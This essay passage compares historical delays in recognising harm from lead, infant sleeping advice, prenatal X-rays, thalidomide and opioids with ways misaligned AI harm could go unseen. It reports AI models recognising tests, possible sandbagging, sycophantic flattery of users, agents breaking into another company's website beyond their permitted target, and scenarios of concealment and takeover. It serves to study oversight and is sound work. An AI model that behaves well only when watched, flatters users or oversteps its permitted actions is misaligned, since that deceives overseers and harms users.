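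The advice also made its own harm harder to detect. Parents who follow medical advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, such as higher income. Suppose half of all families are at low risk and half at high risk. Among babies who sleep on their backs, 1 per 1,000 die in low-risk families and 3 per 1,000 in high-risk families, and sleeping on the front triples both rates. If 80 percent of low-risk families and 40 percent of high-risk families choose the front, the overall death rate would be 5 per 1,000 for front sleepers and 2.5 for back sleepers, so the risk would appear to double rather than triple. If front sleeping raised the risk by only half, front and back sleepers would both have a rate of 2.5, and a study that ignored family background would find no harm.

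Gilbert and colleagues call this a "healthy adopter" effect and found signs of it in the real studies. The combined odds ratio was 2.95 in studies done while the front position was accepted, and 6.91 in studies done after the advice had changed, when the more cautious parents were putting babies to sleep on their backs.

SIDS rates fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries after the campaigns. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice killed about 11,000 babies in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe. The harm came quickly, within months of birth, but it was hard to see because the deaths were scattered among families and some babies already died without explanation.

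X-rays during pregnancy are a less extreme example, because someone did look for the harm. In the 1950s doctors often X-rayed pregnant women to check the baby's position. The Royal College of Physicians (2018) describes how Alice Stewart, an Oxford physician, investigated why more children were developing leukaemia. The Medical Research Council's leukaemia committee refused to fund her, so she used a £1,000 grant from a charity. She spent most of it on train fares to visit all 203 local health departments in England and ask them to help with interviews.

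Stewart published her first results in 1956 and a fuller study in 1958. *Childhood cancer research in Oxford I* (Bithell, Draper and colleagues, 2018) reports that 178 of 1,299 mothers of children who died of cancer had an abdominal X-ray during the pregnancy, compared with 93 of 1,299 mothers of healthy children. The odds of cancer were about twice as high for children exposed to X-rays.

Critics suspected that a mother whose child had died would search her memory harder, so Stewart's team checked the mothers' reports against medical records. Across the whole survey, the records confirmed about 64 percent of the reports and contradicted 5 percent, with the same proportions in both groups (Mole, 1990, *Childhood cancer after prenatal exposure to diagnostic X-ray examinations in Britain*). Most of the rest could not be checked, often because records were missing.

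The strongest evidence against Stewart came from Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who had done much to establish the danger of smoking. With Michael Court-Brown, they followed 39,000 children whose mothers were X-rayed during pregnancy and found no increase in leukaemia. But only about ten children in a group that size would normally have died of the disease. *Pre-natal irradiation and childhood malignancy* (Bithell and Stewart, 1975) later put the increase in cancer risk at 47 percent, which would mean about five more deaths in the group. A study with so few cases had only about a one in four chance of detecting such an increase.

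In 1962 Brian MacMahon confirmed Stewart's finding in a study of more than 700,000 American births, using hospital records instead of mothers' memories. Cancer deaths were about 40 percent higher among the children exposed to X-rays. A later check compared twins with single births. British doctors X-rayed only about a tenth of single pregnancies but more than half of twin pregnancies, mostly because they suspected twins. If the link existed only because doctors tended to X-ray mothers whose children were already at risk, there should have been far fewer extra cancers per X-ray among twins. Mole points out that the rates were almost the same for twins and single births.

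MacMahon confirmed Stewart's first report six years later, but doctors took much longer to change their practice. *Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* reports that the international body that sets standards for radiation protection gave no specific advice about pregnant women until 1965. British doctors did reduce the doses sharply in 1957 and 1958, but Mole attributes this mainly to fear of inherited mutations. The government committee that reviewed the practice did not cite Stewart's papers. The odds ratio for childhood cancer fell from 1.62 among children born in 1954–57 to 1.23 among those born in 1958–61. X-rays then became more common again, and about 12 percent of pregnant women were still having them around 1981, when ultrasound was replacing them.

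Both cases involved interested parties. Obstetricians valued X-rays, Western governments were promoting nuclear energy, and the experts who had recommended front sleeping had their reputations to consider. But nobody ran a campaign like the tobacco companies', and the delays still lasted years or decades.

### A short delay despite an industry

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. Many had hands or feet attached almost directly to the body.

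Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, date the first description of this new pattern to 1960. Doctors in many places noticed an increase the following year. On 15 November 1961 the geneticist Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected its drug, thalidomide, and a newspaper soon reported his suspicion. Grünenthal withdrew the drug on 26 November, 11 days after Lenz's warning and less than two years after the pattern was first described. MyJoyOnline recounts that the British distributor did the same a few days later.

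If the prosecutors at the later criminal trial were right, the company was not scrupulous. They accused nine defendants of suppressing reports of other side effects and using money to obtain favourable ones, and they noted that the sales department had called the drug "the apple of our eye". The Sydney Morning Herald reported that the defendants denied the charges and maintained that nobody had proved thalidomide caused the deformities. The tobacco companies took a similar position, but thalidomide had been off the market for years by the time of the trial.

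Thalidomide's harm was discovered so quickly because the limb defects it caused were otherwise so rare that a few cases in one hospital were alarming. A doctor who saw one more unexplained infant death had no particular reason to suspect that the baby's sleeping position was to blame. The share of babies harmed was not much larger for thalidomide than for front sleeping. At the peak in Hamburg, Lenz and Knapp found these malformations in 1.7 per 1,000 newborns, while the 11,000 deaths that Gilbert and colleagues attribute to the old advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts come to roughly 1 per 1,000 births.

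Thalidomide also caused nerve damage, a slower and less distinctive side effect. At the end of 1960 the physician Leslie Florence reported in the *British Medical Journal* that patients who took the drug for eight months or more had developed tingling in their hands and feet, cold extremities and leg cramps. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* notes that the symptoms subsided when the patients stopped taking it. The company went on selling the drug for almost another year. The same evidence had a greater effect in the United States, where thalidomide could not be sold without the FDA's approval. *Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes the agency's refusal to the reports of nerve damage.

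The warning about nerve damage helped Lenz find the greater danger, birth defects. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, the father of an affected child told Lenz he suspected the tablets because he had read that they could damage nerves. The company might have learned of the danger much earlier. *The History of Thalidomide* states that nobody tested the drug on pregnant animals before people used it, and that researchers produced malformations in rats and rabbits only five months after its withdrawal.

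Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied a much larger sample in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They looked for every prescription medicine that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects since 1950. The median time from the first published report of the side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was 6 years, and the middle half of the drugs took between 1 and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years.

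Reassurance about lead and cigarettes was slow to end by this standard. It lasted at least 34 years after Randolph Byers's 1943 study of poisoned children and at least 18 years after Franz Hermann Müller's 1939 study of smokers, the first comparable reports. The makers of the withdrawn medicines also had money at stake, so commercial interest alone does not explain delays that long.

The evidence behind the withdrawals suggests another reason. For 71 percent of the medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal was at the level of case reports, which usually describe individual patients. Liver damage was the most common problem. Doctors can often connect an unusual liver failure with a new drug, but they cannot tell whether lead caused one child's mediocre test score.

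Onakpoya and colleagues also found that when a drug's side effects were discovered sooner after launch, the time from discovery to withdrawal was no shorter. Of the drugs they studied, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. But their sample contains only drugs eventually withdrawn for safety reasons, so it omits harmful drugs that are still on sale and those whose harm nobody has noticed. It also has no information on how profitable each drug was or how hard its maker fought to keep it on sale.

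### The same product where sellers had less influence

Countries restricted lead paint decades apart. Markowitz and Rosner, in *"Cater to the Children"* (2000), list about a dozen that had restricted white lead, the main lead pigment, by 1934. France, Belgium and Austria acted in 1909, and others followed after a 1921 international convention called for a ban on white lead inside most buildings. The United States did not ban lead paint in homes nationally until 1978.

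American doctors had evidence of the danger by 1914, when two physicians in Baltimore described a boy who had died after chewing the paint on his crib. Convulsions and deaths in children were much easier to recognise than a loss of 4 IQ points, so a powerful industry seems to have delayed action on a visible harm. The United States was the world's largest producer of lead, and its paint makers kept advertising white lead as suitable for children's rooms. In France and Belgium, by contrast, producers of zinc pigments stood to gain from a ban.

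The comparison is imperfect. The European laws were meant mainly to protect painters, who had a recognised occupational disease and unions to complain about it. The United States did not join the International Labour Organization, which had drawn up the convention, until 1934, and its states rather than the federal government regulated most such matters. The Europeans were not generally more alert to lead, either. France, Belgium, Britain and Sweden all restricted white lead and then allowed leaded gasoline for decades. People who breathed exhaust usually lacked the recognisable symptoms that painters with lead poisoning could show a doctor.

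A comparison between American states better isolates the effect of a company's marketing. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, doctors in California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had to prescribe such drugs on three-copy forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Purdue's market research before the launch found that doctors in a state with these forms were unenthusiastic about the drug, which gave the company reason to concentrate its marketing elsewhere.

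*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses these five states to estimate how the drug and its promotion affected the rest of the country. It compares changes in overdose death rates rather than the rates themselves. For example, if deaths rise by 10 per 100,000 people in the other states and by 4 in the five, the estimated effect is 6 per 100,000. This assumes that deaths would otherwise have risen equally in both groups.

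In the years after OxyContin's launch in 1996, its supply per person was more than 50 percent lower in the five states with the forms than in the other states. The five states had higher overdose death rates before the launch, but the other states soon overtook them, and deaths grew more slowly in the five states for the next twenty years. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had about 4.5 fewer overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year between 1996 and 2017 if they had also had the forms. States that had dropped similar forms shortly before 1996 fared like the rest of the country, so the result is probably not due to some other lasting difference in states that choose strict rules.

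The forms may have directly deterred doctors from prescribing, as well as discouraging Purdue from advertising to them, and the study cannot fully separate these effects. It also measures prescriptions and deaths, not what experts believed. Pain specialists in Texas read the same journals and the same 1997 consensus statement as their colleagues in Ohio, so the national reassurance was much the same in both groups of states even though the harm was very different. Purdue's promotion could have caused many deaths without prolonging the experts' mistake.

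### What a handful of disasters can show

The table gives two figures for each delay, because counting from the first evidence can make the response to a harm seem quick when nobody had looked for that harm. For face-down sleeping, the second figure depends on whether the evidence became good enough in 1970 or 1986.

| Case | Commercial interest | From first use to change | From first good evidence to change |
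|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, poisoned workers | Strong | 2 years | About 6 months |
| Leaded gasoline, children's intelligence | Strong | 54 to 68 years | Up to 16 years |
| Face-down sleeping | Little | 45 to 48 years | 2 to 21 years |
| X-rays in pregnancy | Little | Not clear | 6 years until confirmation, about 25 until the practice became rare |
| Thalidomide | Strong | 4 years | Less than 2 years |
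| 462 withdrawn medicines (median) | Strong | 18 years | 6 years from first report |

The changes are of different kinds, including suspended sales, new advice and a new official view, so only large differences between the rows mean much. Face-down sleeping lasted nearly as long as the official reassurance about lead, even though no industry defended it. Thalidomide, whose maker had strong reasons to defend it, lasted only four years.

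All these cases are famous because they ended badly. A single example is still enough to prove that a dangerous consensus can last for decades without industry money, but we cannot use these cases to estimate how often this happens. For that we would need to know about all the products and practices that experts called safe, including the many that were safe and those whose dangers someone caught early. Thalidomide in the United States is one of the few early catches that people remember, largely because other countries had approved the drug.

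The selection also makes it hard to estimate how much industry money adds. A company has more reason to fight when giving up a product would be expensive, and a better chance of succeeding when the harm is hard to see, so industry money and slow harm tend to occur together. The cases without an industry are too few, and too different from lead and cigarettes, to show how long the reassurances about those products would have lasted without industry money.

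The effort needed to find the harm is easier to judge. Stewart's grant was too small to pay for much laboratory work. By 1970, two small studies had already pointed to the danger of putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Thalidomide could have been tested on pregnant rabbits before it went on sale. In each case, somebody could have looked for the harm sooner with modest resources, whether or not a company stood to lose from the answer.

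## How harm from misaligned AI could stay unseen until wide deployment

Before releasing a new model, AI developers usually test it for harm with thousands of questions, ask experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publish some of the results. Harm from a misaligned system could still go undetected in four ways. A failure could be too rare to turn up in testing. The model could behave better when it recognises a test. The harm to each user could be too small to notice. Or people could lose influence over their own institutions so gradually that no test of a single model would reveal it.

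### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose an AI system does something seriously harmful once in every 10 million conversations. A developer who tests it on 100,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure even once. If the public then has a billion conversations with the system each day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day.

The calculation used earlier for the 134 drivers and garage workers examined in 1926, known as the rule of three, also applies to AI tests. If n independent tests find no failures, they exclude only failure rates above about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 100,000 such tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures a day across a billion daily conversations. To exclude a rate of one in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

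*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test question is to produce harmful behaviour, called the question's elicitation probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Researchers can estimate the elicitation probability by asking the question many times. For one particular answer, they can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives each word. Tests that produce no harmful answers can therefore still show which questions were most likely to produce one.

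The highest elicitation probabilities turned out to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grew. If Q(n) is the level that only one question in n reaches, then for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose that the riskiest question in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴ tries. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest question in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

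To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used a small sample of the questions to predict the worst result in a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all sample sizes. Forecasts that are too low can make a model seem safer than it is, and this method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

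The researchers also tested forecasts of misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would gain it power, keep it from being switched off, or move a copy of it elsewhere. They used a small sample of the instructions to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer, and were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, which were those where no instructions in the small sample had made the model favour the misaligned answer.

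The method has not closed the gap between testing and use. Its longest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in scale, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase. It also assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will adapt to its refusals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues propose another way to estimate these risks. They point out that current safety tests focus on which questions cause harm and neglect the randomness of the answers.

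A rare failure can go unnoticed before release, and whether people notice it afterwards depends on what the harm looks like. If 100 conversations a day ended in a bizarre and obvious disaster, people would soon connect them, as doctors connected the limb defects that thalidomide caused. People would be less likely to connect the cases if those conversations contained plausible but dangerous medical advice, because each patient's doctor would see only another unexplained setback.

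### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption was safe for lead, but it is less safe for recent AI models, which sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests of the model, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. The company told readers to consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. The news site Transformer quotes the conclusion of Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, that because the model showed so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial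 evidence that it was aligned or misaligned. Another news site, Forkast, reports that Apollo found signs of this awareness in 41.1 percent of samples when the model was set to high reasoning effort.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99.9 percent of tests. Of 100,000 tests, only about 100 measure its ordinary behaviour, and the chance that it passes all 100 is about 90 percent. The same model would have failed about 100 of the 100,000 tests if it could not recognise them. If every test is clean, the developer will believe that the results exclude failure rates above 3 in 100,000, when they exclude only rates above 3 in 100.

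A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so awareness alone is not evidence of bad behaviour. But researchers mostly learn about this awareness from a model's written reasoning, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it there. Transformer also quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to "sandbag" (do badly on purpose), the company would probably not catch it.

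Developers can make tests harder for a model to detect by building them from real work. The Astra card includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI made by simulating deployment on its own staff's coding tasks. Such a test contains fewer of the artificial details that reveal an invented scenario.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives another answer in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks today's models have only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or pursue it too eagerly, but they do not pretend to do it while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. If so, one model can monitor another with little risk that the two will collude. Barak also wants developers to monitor models throughout training, because scheming is easier to catch when it first appears than after a model has become good at it.

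This is a reasonable strategy if deception begins clumsily. Barak concedes that scheming could emerge in more capable models and that testing for it will get harder as models learn more about their own situation. Some people suspect that current models already scheme too well for anyone to notice. No clean test result could refute that suspicion, which makes it as hard to assess as the tobacco companies' claim that there was "no proof", though here the missing evidence would make people too worried rather than too relaxed.

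### Small harms to many users

Even a common, visible failure can get through testing if nobody thinks to measure it. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

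The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the user trial, and released the update despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so a test of whether users like a model will give a sycophantic model a good score, much as a patient with an opioid addiction may be very satisfied with a doctor who raises the dose.

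OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The harmful change therefore reached a huge number of people, but it lasted only days, whereas the corresponding delay for lead and cigarettes was decades.

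The discovery was quick largely because the change was large. Suppose instead that an update raised the share of conversations in which the assistant endorses a false belief from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. Someone who has ten conversations a week would receive one extra endorsement about every two years and could not notice the change. At a billion conversations a day, there would be a million extra endorsements daily. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, a developer would need to grade about 163,000 conversations with each version. That is a tiny part of a day's use, so a large AI company could easily run the study, but it would be nearly impossible for anyone without access to the conversations.

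Companies have begun to publish some of these figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

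These numbers do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will use a chatbot. If using ChatGPT had raised the share with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.065 to 0.07 percent, it would have affected 40,000 people in a week, but nobody could detect this from the published figure alone. To find the effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or randomly assign users to different versions. The first comparison will get harder as more people use AI because there will be fewer non-users to study, a problem Geoffrey Rose described using the example of a country where everyone smokes.

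Rare conditions are also hard to count. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million messages, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistaken. A detector that looks at one message at a time may also miss people whose condition shows only over weeks. In a later post, OpenAI describes such signals as subtle, spread across messages, and sometimes hidden in ordinary conversation.

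The most detailed study of small harms, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or hand over personal decisions to it. The worst cases of the first risk included conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

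Severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. A developer who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47 percent chance of finding none. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers chose as a conservative figure for a large chatbot, about 76,000 a day would carry this risk. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up some 40 percent of use. Tests that focus on programming and mathematics would therefore miss most of the risk.

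The researchers also found signs that some users had been harmed, not just put at risk. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 percent, a user appeared to have acted in a way that did not reflect their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets an action months later has no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

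Most people who adopted false beliefs went on believing them. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually come to believe something false. People who had sent messages they regretted gave lower ratings. User ratings can therefore reveal harms that users recognise, but can also make harms they don't recognise look like good service.

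The study's classifier usually came within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, so the exact share of severe cases is uncertain. The researchers saw each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether the model, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Anthropic employed two of the main researchers and supplied the data. As with lead, the company that sells the product has the best means of studying it, although in this case it published unflattering results.

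### A slow loss of human influence

Even perfect measurement of every conversation might miss harm that consists of a change in how society works. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, described such a change in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to be much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than at achieving what people really want. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true.

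At first people would notice when the measured goal differed from the real one, and they would choose better measures. Over time, Christiano argued, the systems would become too complex for people to correct without more AI, which would also be pursuing easily measured goals. Police departments might hide complaints and companies might manipulate their customers while the official figures improved. People would really be getting richer for a while, so experts could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thought there might never be a clear point when most people recognised the failure. The essay also describes a more sudden route to disaster, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until they no longer need to.

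*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the slow version into a fuller argument. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and household spending about 70 percent. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and a government that treats its people badly enough will eventually run short of all three.

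If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would come under pressure to use it, because those that refused would fall behind. Once they relied on AI instead of people, they would have less reason to care what people wanted. The researchers compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need to tax them. Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

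This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Misalignment here therefore covers more than systems with unintended aims, and testing models one at a time could not refute the argument.

Prosperity could also hide the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth, services improve and crime falls, while human decisions matter less and less. They acknowledge that we lack an external reference point for measuring how well a society serves human interests. Lead researchers had a similar problem before Clair Patterson estimated how much lead the human body would naturally contain. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and of major company decisions, how much popular culture people create, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

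Critics doubt that events would unfold so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A recession, a war or a political backlash could interrupt either process. Barak considers the related fear that AI will create a permanent underclass, and thinks democracies would not tolerate one because governments would have to respond if most voters suffered.

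That objection is weaker if people don't suffer early but become richer first, and find out only later that their votes and strikes have lost their power. Barak's own guess is that AI might turn out badly as a "hot mess" in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single event or cause, which is also close to the slow scenario.

The evidence for this route is so far almost entirely argument. The other three rest on experiments or records of real use, but nobody has measured the kind of loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The measures they propose would at least make the theory easier to test. Labour's share of American income has been fairly stable for over a century. If it stayed near 60 percent while AI took over much of the work people now do, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If it fell steadily during an economic boom, that would be a sign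 of harm even if most people felt better off.

### What silence is worth

All four routes raise the question of how much safer we should think a system is if it has been in use for some time and nobody has found serious harm. That depends on how likely someone would have been to find such harm if it existed.

Let p be the probability we gave to serious harm before looking, and let d be the probability that our tests and records would have revealed the harm if it existed. A harmful system stays silent with probability 1 − d. If we ignore false alarms, a harmless one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm after silence is

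p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 0.3. If d is 0.9, silence lowers the probability to 0.041, which is a good reason to be less worried. If d is 0.01, silence lowers the probability only to 0.298. The table applies the formula to some of the earlier examples, assuming in each case a 30 percent chance that the system has the failure described.

| Failure in ordinary use | Tests, all clean | Chance the tests would have caught it (d) | Probability that the failure exists |
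|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.298 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.136 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.95 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 1,000, but the model recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves well in them | 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.279 |

The value of d varies by harm, even for the same product and study. The doctors who examined garage workers in 1926 had a good chance of finding common and severe lead poisoning, so finding none was informative. They had almost no chance of finding a loss of intelligence in children, whom they did not examine. Similarly, years without an AI catastrophe are good evidence against a kind of failure that would have caused one quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether people are slowly losing the ability to run their own institutions.

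Repeating a test helps only if the repetitions have different weaknesses. Three independent tests that each have a 50 percent chance of finding a harm together have an 87.5 percent chance, and three clean results would reduce the probability that the harm exists from 0.3 to 0.05. If all three tests would miss the harm for the same reason, the first clean result reduces the probability to 0.18 and the other two add no information. OpenAI's evaluations and its trial with users both missed the sycophancy in April 2025 because neither was designed to measure it.

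People will also disagree about p and d. Even weak reassurance will satisfy someone who starts with p at 0.01, and a company has an interest in a high estimate of d. Researchers can check d by building a model with a known fault, hiding it among normal ones, and seeing whether the testers find it. This is easier to do with software than with a chemical that people breathe.

### How AI differs from lead and tobacco

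The delay before lung cancer is biological, so the disease develops no sooner among 40 million smokers than among 40,000, although researchers can find early cases more easily in the larger group. A rare AI failure has no such delay. At a billion conversations a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will occur about every 15 minutes on average, starting on the first day. If it takes years to come to light, that will be because people failed to recognise or report it. A slow loss of human influence, by contrast, would take as long as society takes to hand over the work to AI.

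Researchers can also rerun an AI system. Herbert Needleman had to reconstruct children's exposure to lead from their milk teeth, and could never find out how the same child would have done without it. A developer can give the same conversation to two versions of a model thousands of times and count the differences. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website of another AI company, Hugging Face, in 2026, OpenAI turned the incident into a test of whether a model given a very hard task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. It is harder to know how much of this improvement carries over to real work, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

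Developers can keep detailed records as well. OpenAI says it monitors everything Astra does in internal use, including its written reasoning. No one had anything like this for cigarettes. But the records may become harder to interpret. Transformer describes Astra's written reasoning as drastically less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, while Forkast reports that monitors given only its actions perform better than they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Records of conversations also leave out what users do afterwards, and companies do not keep them forever. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study trends over time, because Anthropic deletes ordinary ones sooner.

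AI products change much faster than gasoline or cigarettes did. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Such rapid change allows quick repairs. OpenAI estimates that between August and October 2025 it reduced the share of ChatGPT's responses that fell short of its standards in several kinds of mental health conversation by 65 to 80 percent. But rapid change also makes long studies difficult. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill could follow doctors for years because a cigarette in 1956 was much like one in 1951. Anyone who followed chatbot users for five years would be studying dozens of products, and the developer could truthfully say that the version responsible for any harm was no longer on sale.

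People concealed the harm from lead, as when managers kept quiet about poisonings at the Deepwater plant, and other people could eventually expose them. An AI system that behaved well only under observation would itself conceal the harm it could do. Better ways of observing the system would not necessarily solve this problem, because a more capable system might also be better at recognising when it was being observed.

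Finally, society could recover from discovering the harm from lead late, though many of the children harmed could not. Once Americans burned less leaded gasoline, the lead in their blood fell by more than a third within a few years. Society might not be able to reverse some harm from AI. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to a vast number of AI systems that were collectively much more powerful than humans. By the time people wanted to reverse the change, they would have no alternative to those systems, and the systems could stop them. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe the loss of human influence they fear as "effectively irreversible".

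Whether that is right depends on how much people hand over to AI and what they keep to fall back on. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in about a day because the previous version was still available. A government that had given its tax collection, policing and legal drafting to AI could take that work back only if it still had officials who knew how to do it.

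## Whether misaligned AI gives early and visible warnings

People will find it easier to keep a fallback if smaller failures alert them before they have handed too much over to AI. A failure is a warning shot if people can see the harm, the harm is small compared with the underlying danger, the failure is more likely if that danger is real than if it is not, and there is still time to act. This definition doesn't require anyone to respond. People often use the term only for events that changed somebody's mind, which makes it true by definition that warning shots work.

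### Three predictions

Some people expect serious misalignment to give no usable warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the classic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). A capable system with aims of its own would have a reason to cooperate while weak, because people would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. It would turn against them only when it was strong enough to succeed, so its earlier good behaviour would not be evidence that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has long held a similar view.

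The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's faults to become visible and institutions to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to notice problems and regulate. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

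The same essay contains an example that supports its argument less well. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. Unlike the Flash Crash, which anyone watching share prices could see, the missed cases could be found only by comparing the tool's alerts with what happened to the patients.

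A third group expects that warnings will come but that people will mistake them for minor faults. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in commercial AI systems as "glitches", and that humans could lose control in small steps while a system appears normal most of the time. Tkeshelashvili and two colleagues propose five levels of severity for such behaviour. People can still reverse the damage at Level 3, but may be unable to at Level 4 because the system may be hiding what it does or working against the safeguards.

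### The break-in at Hugging Face

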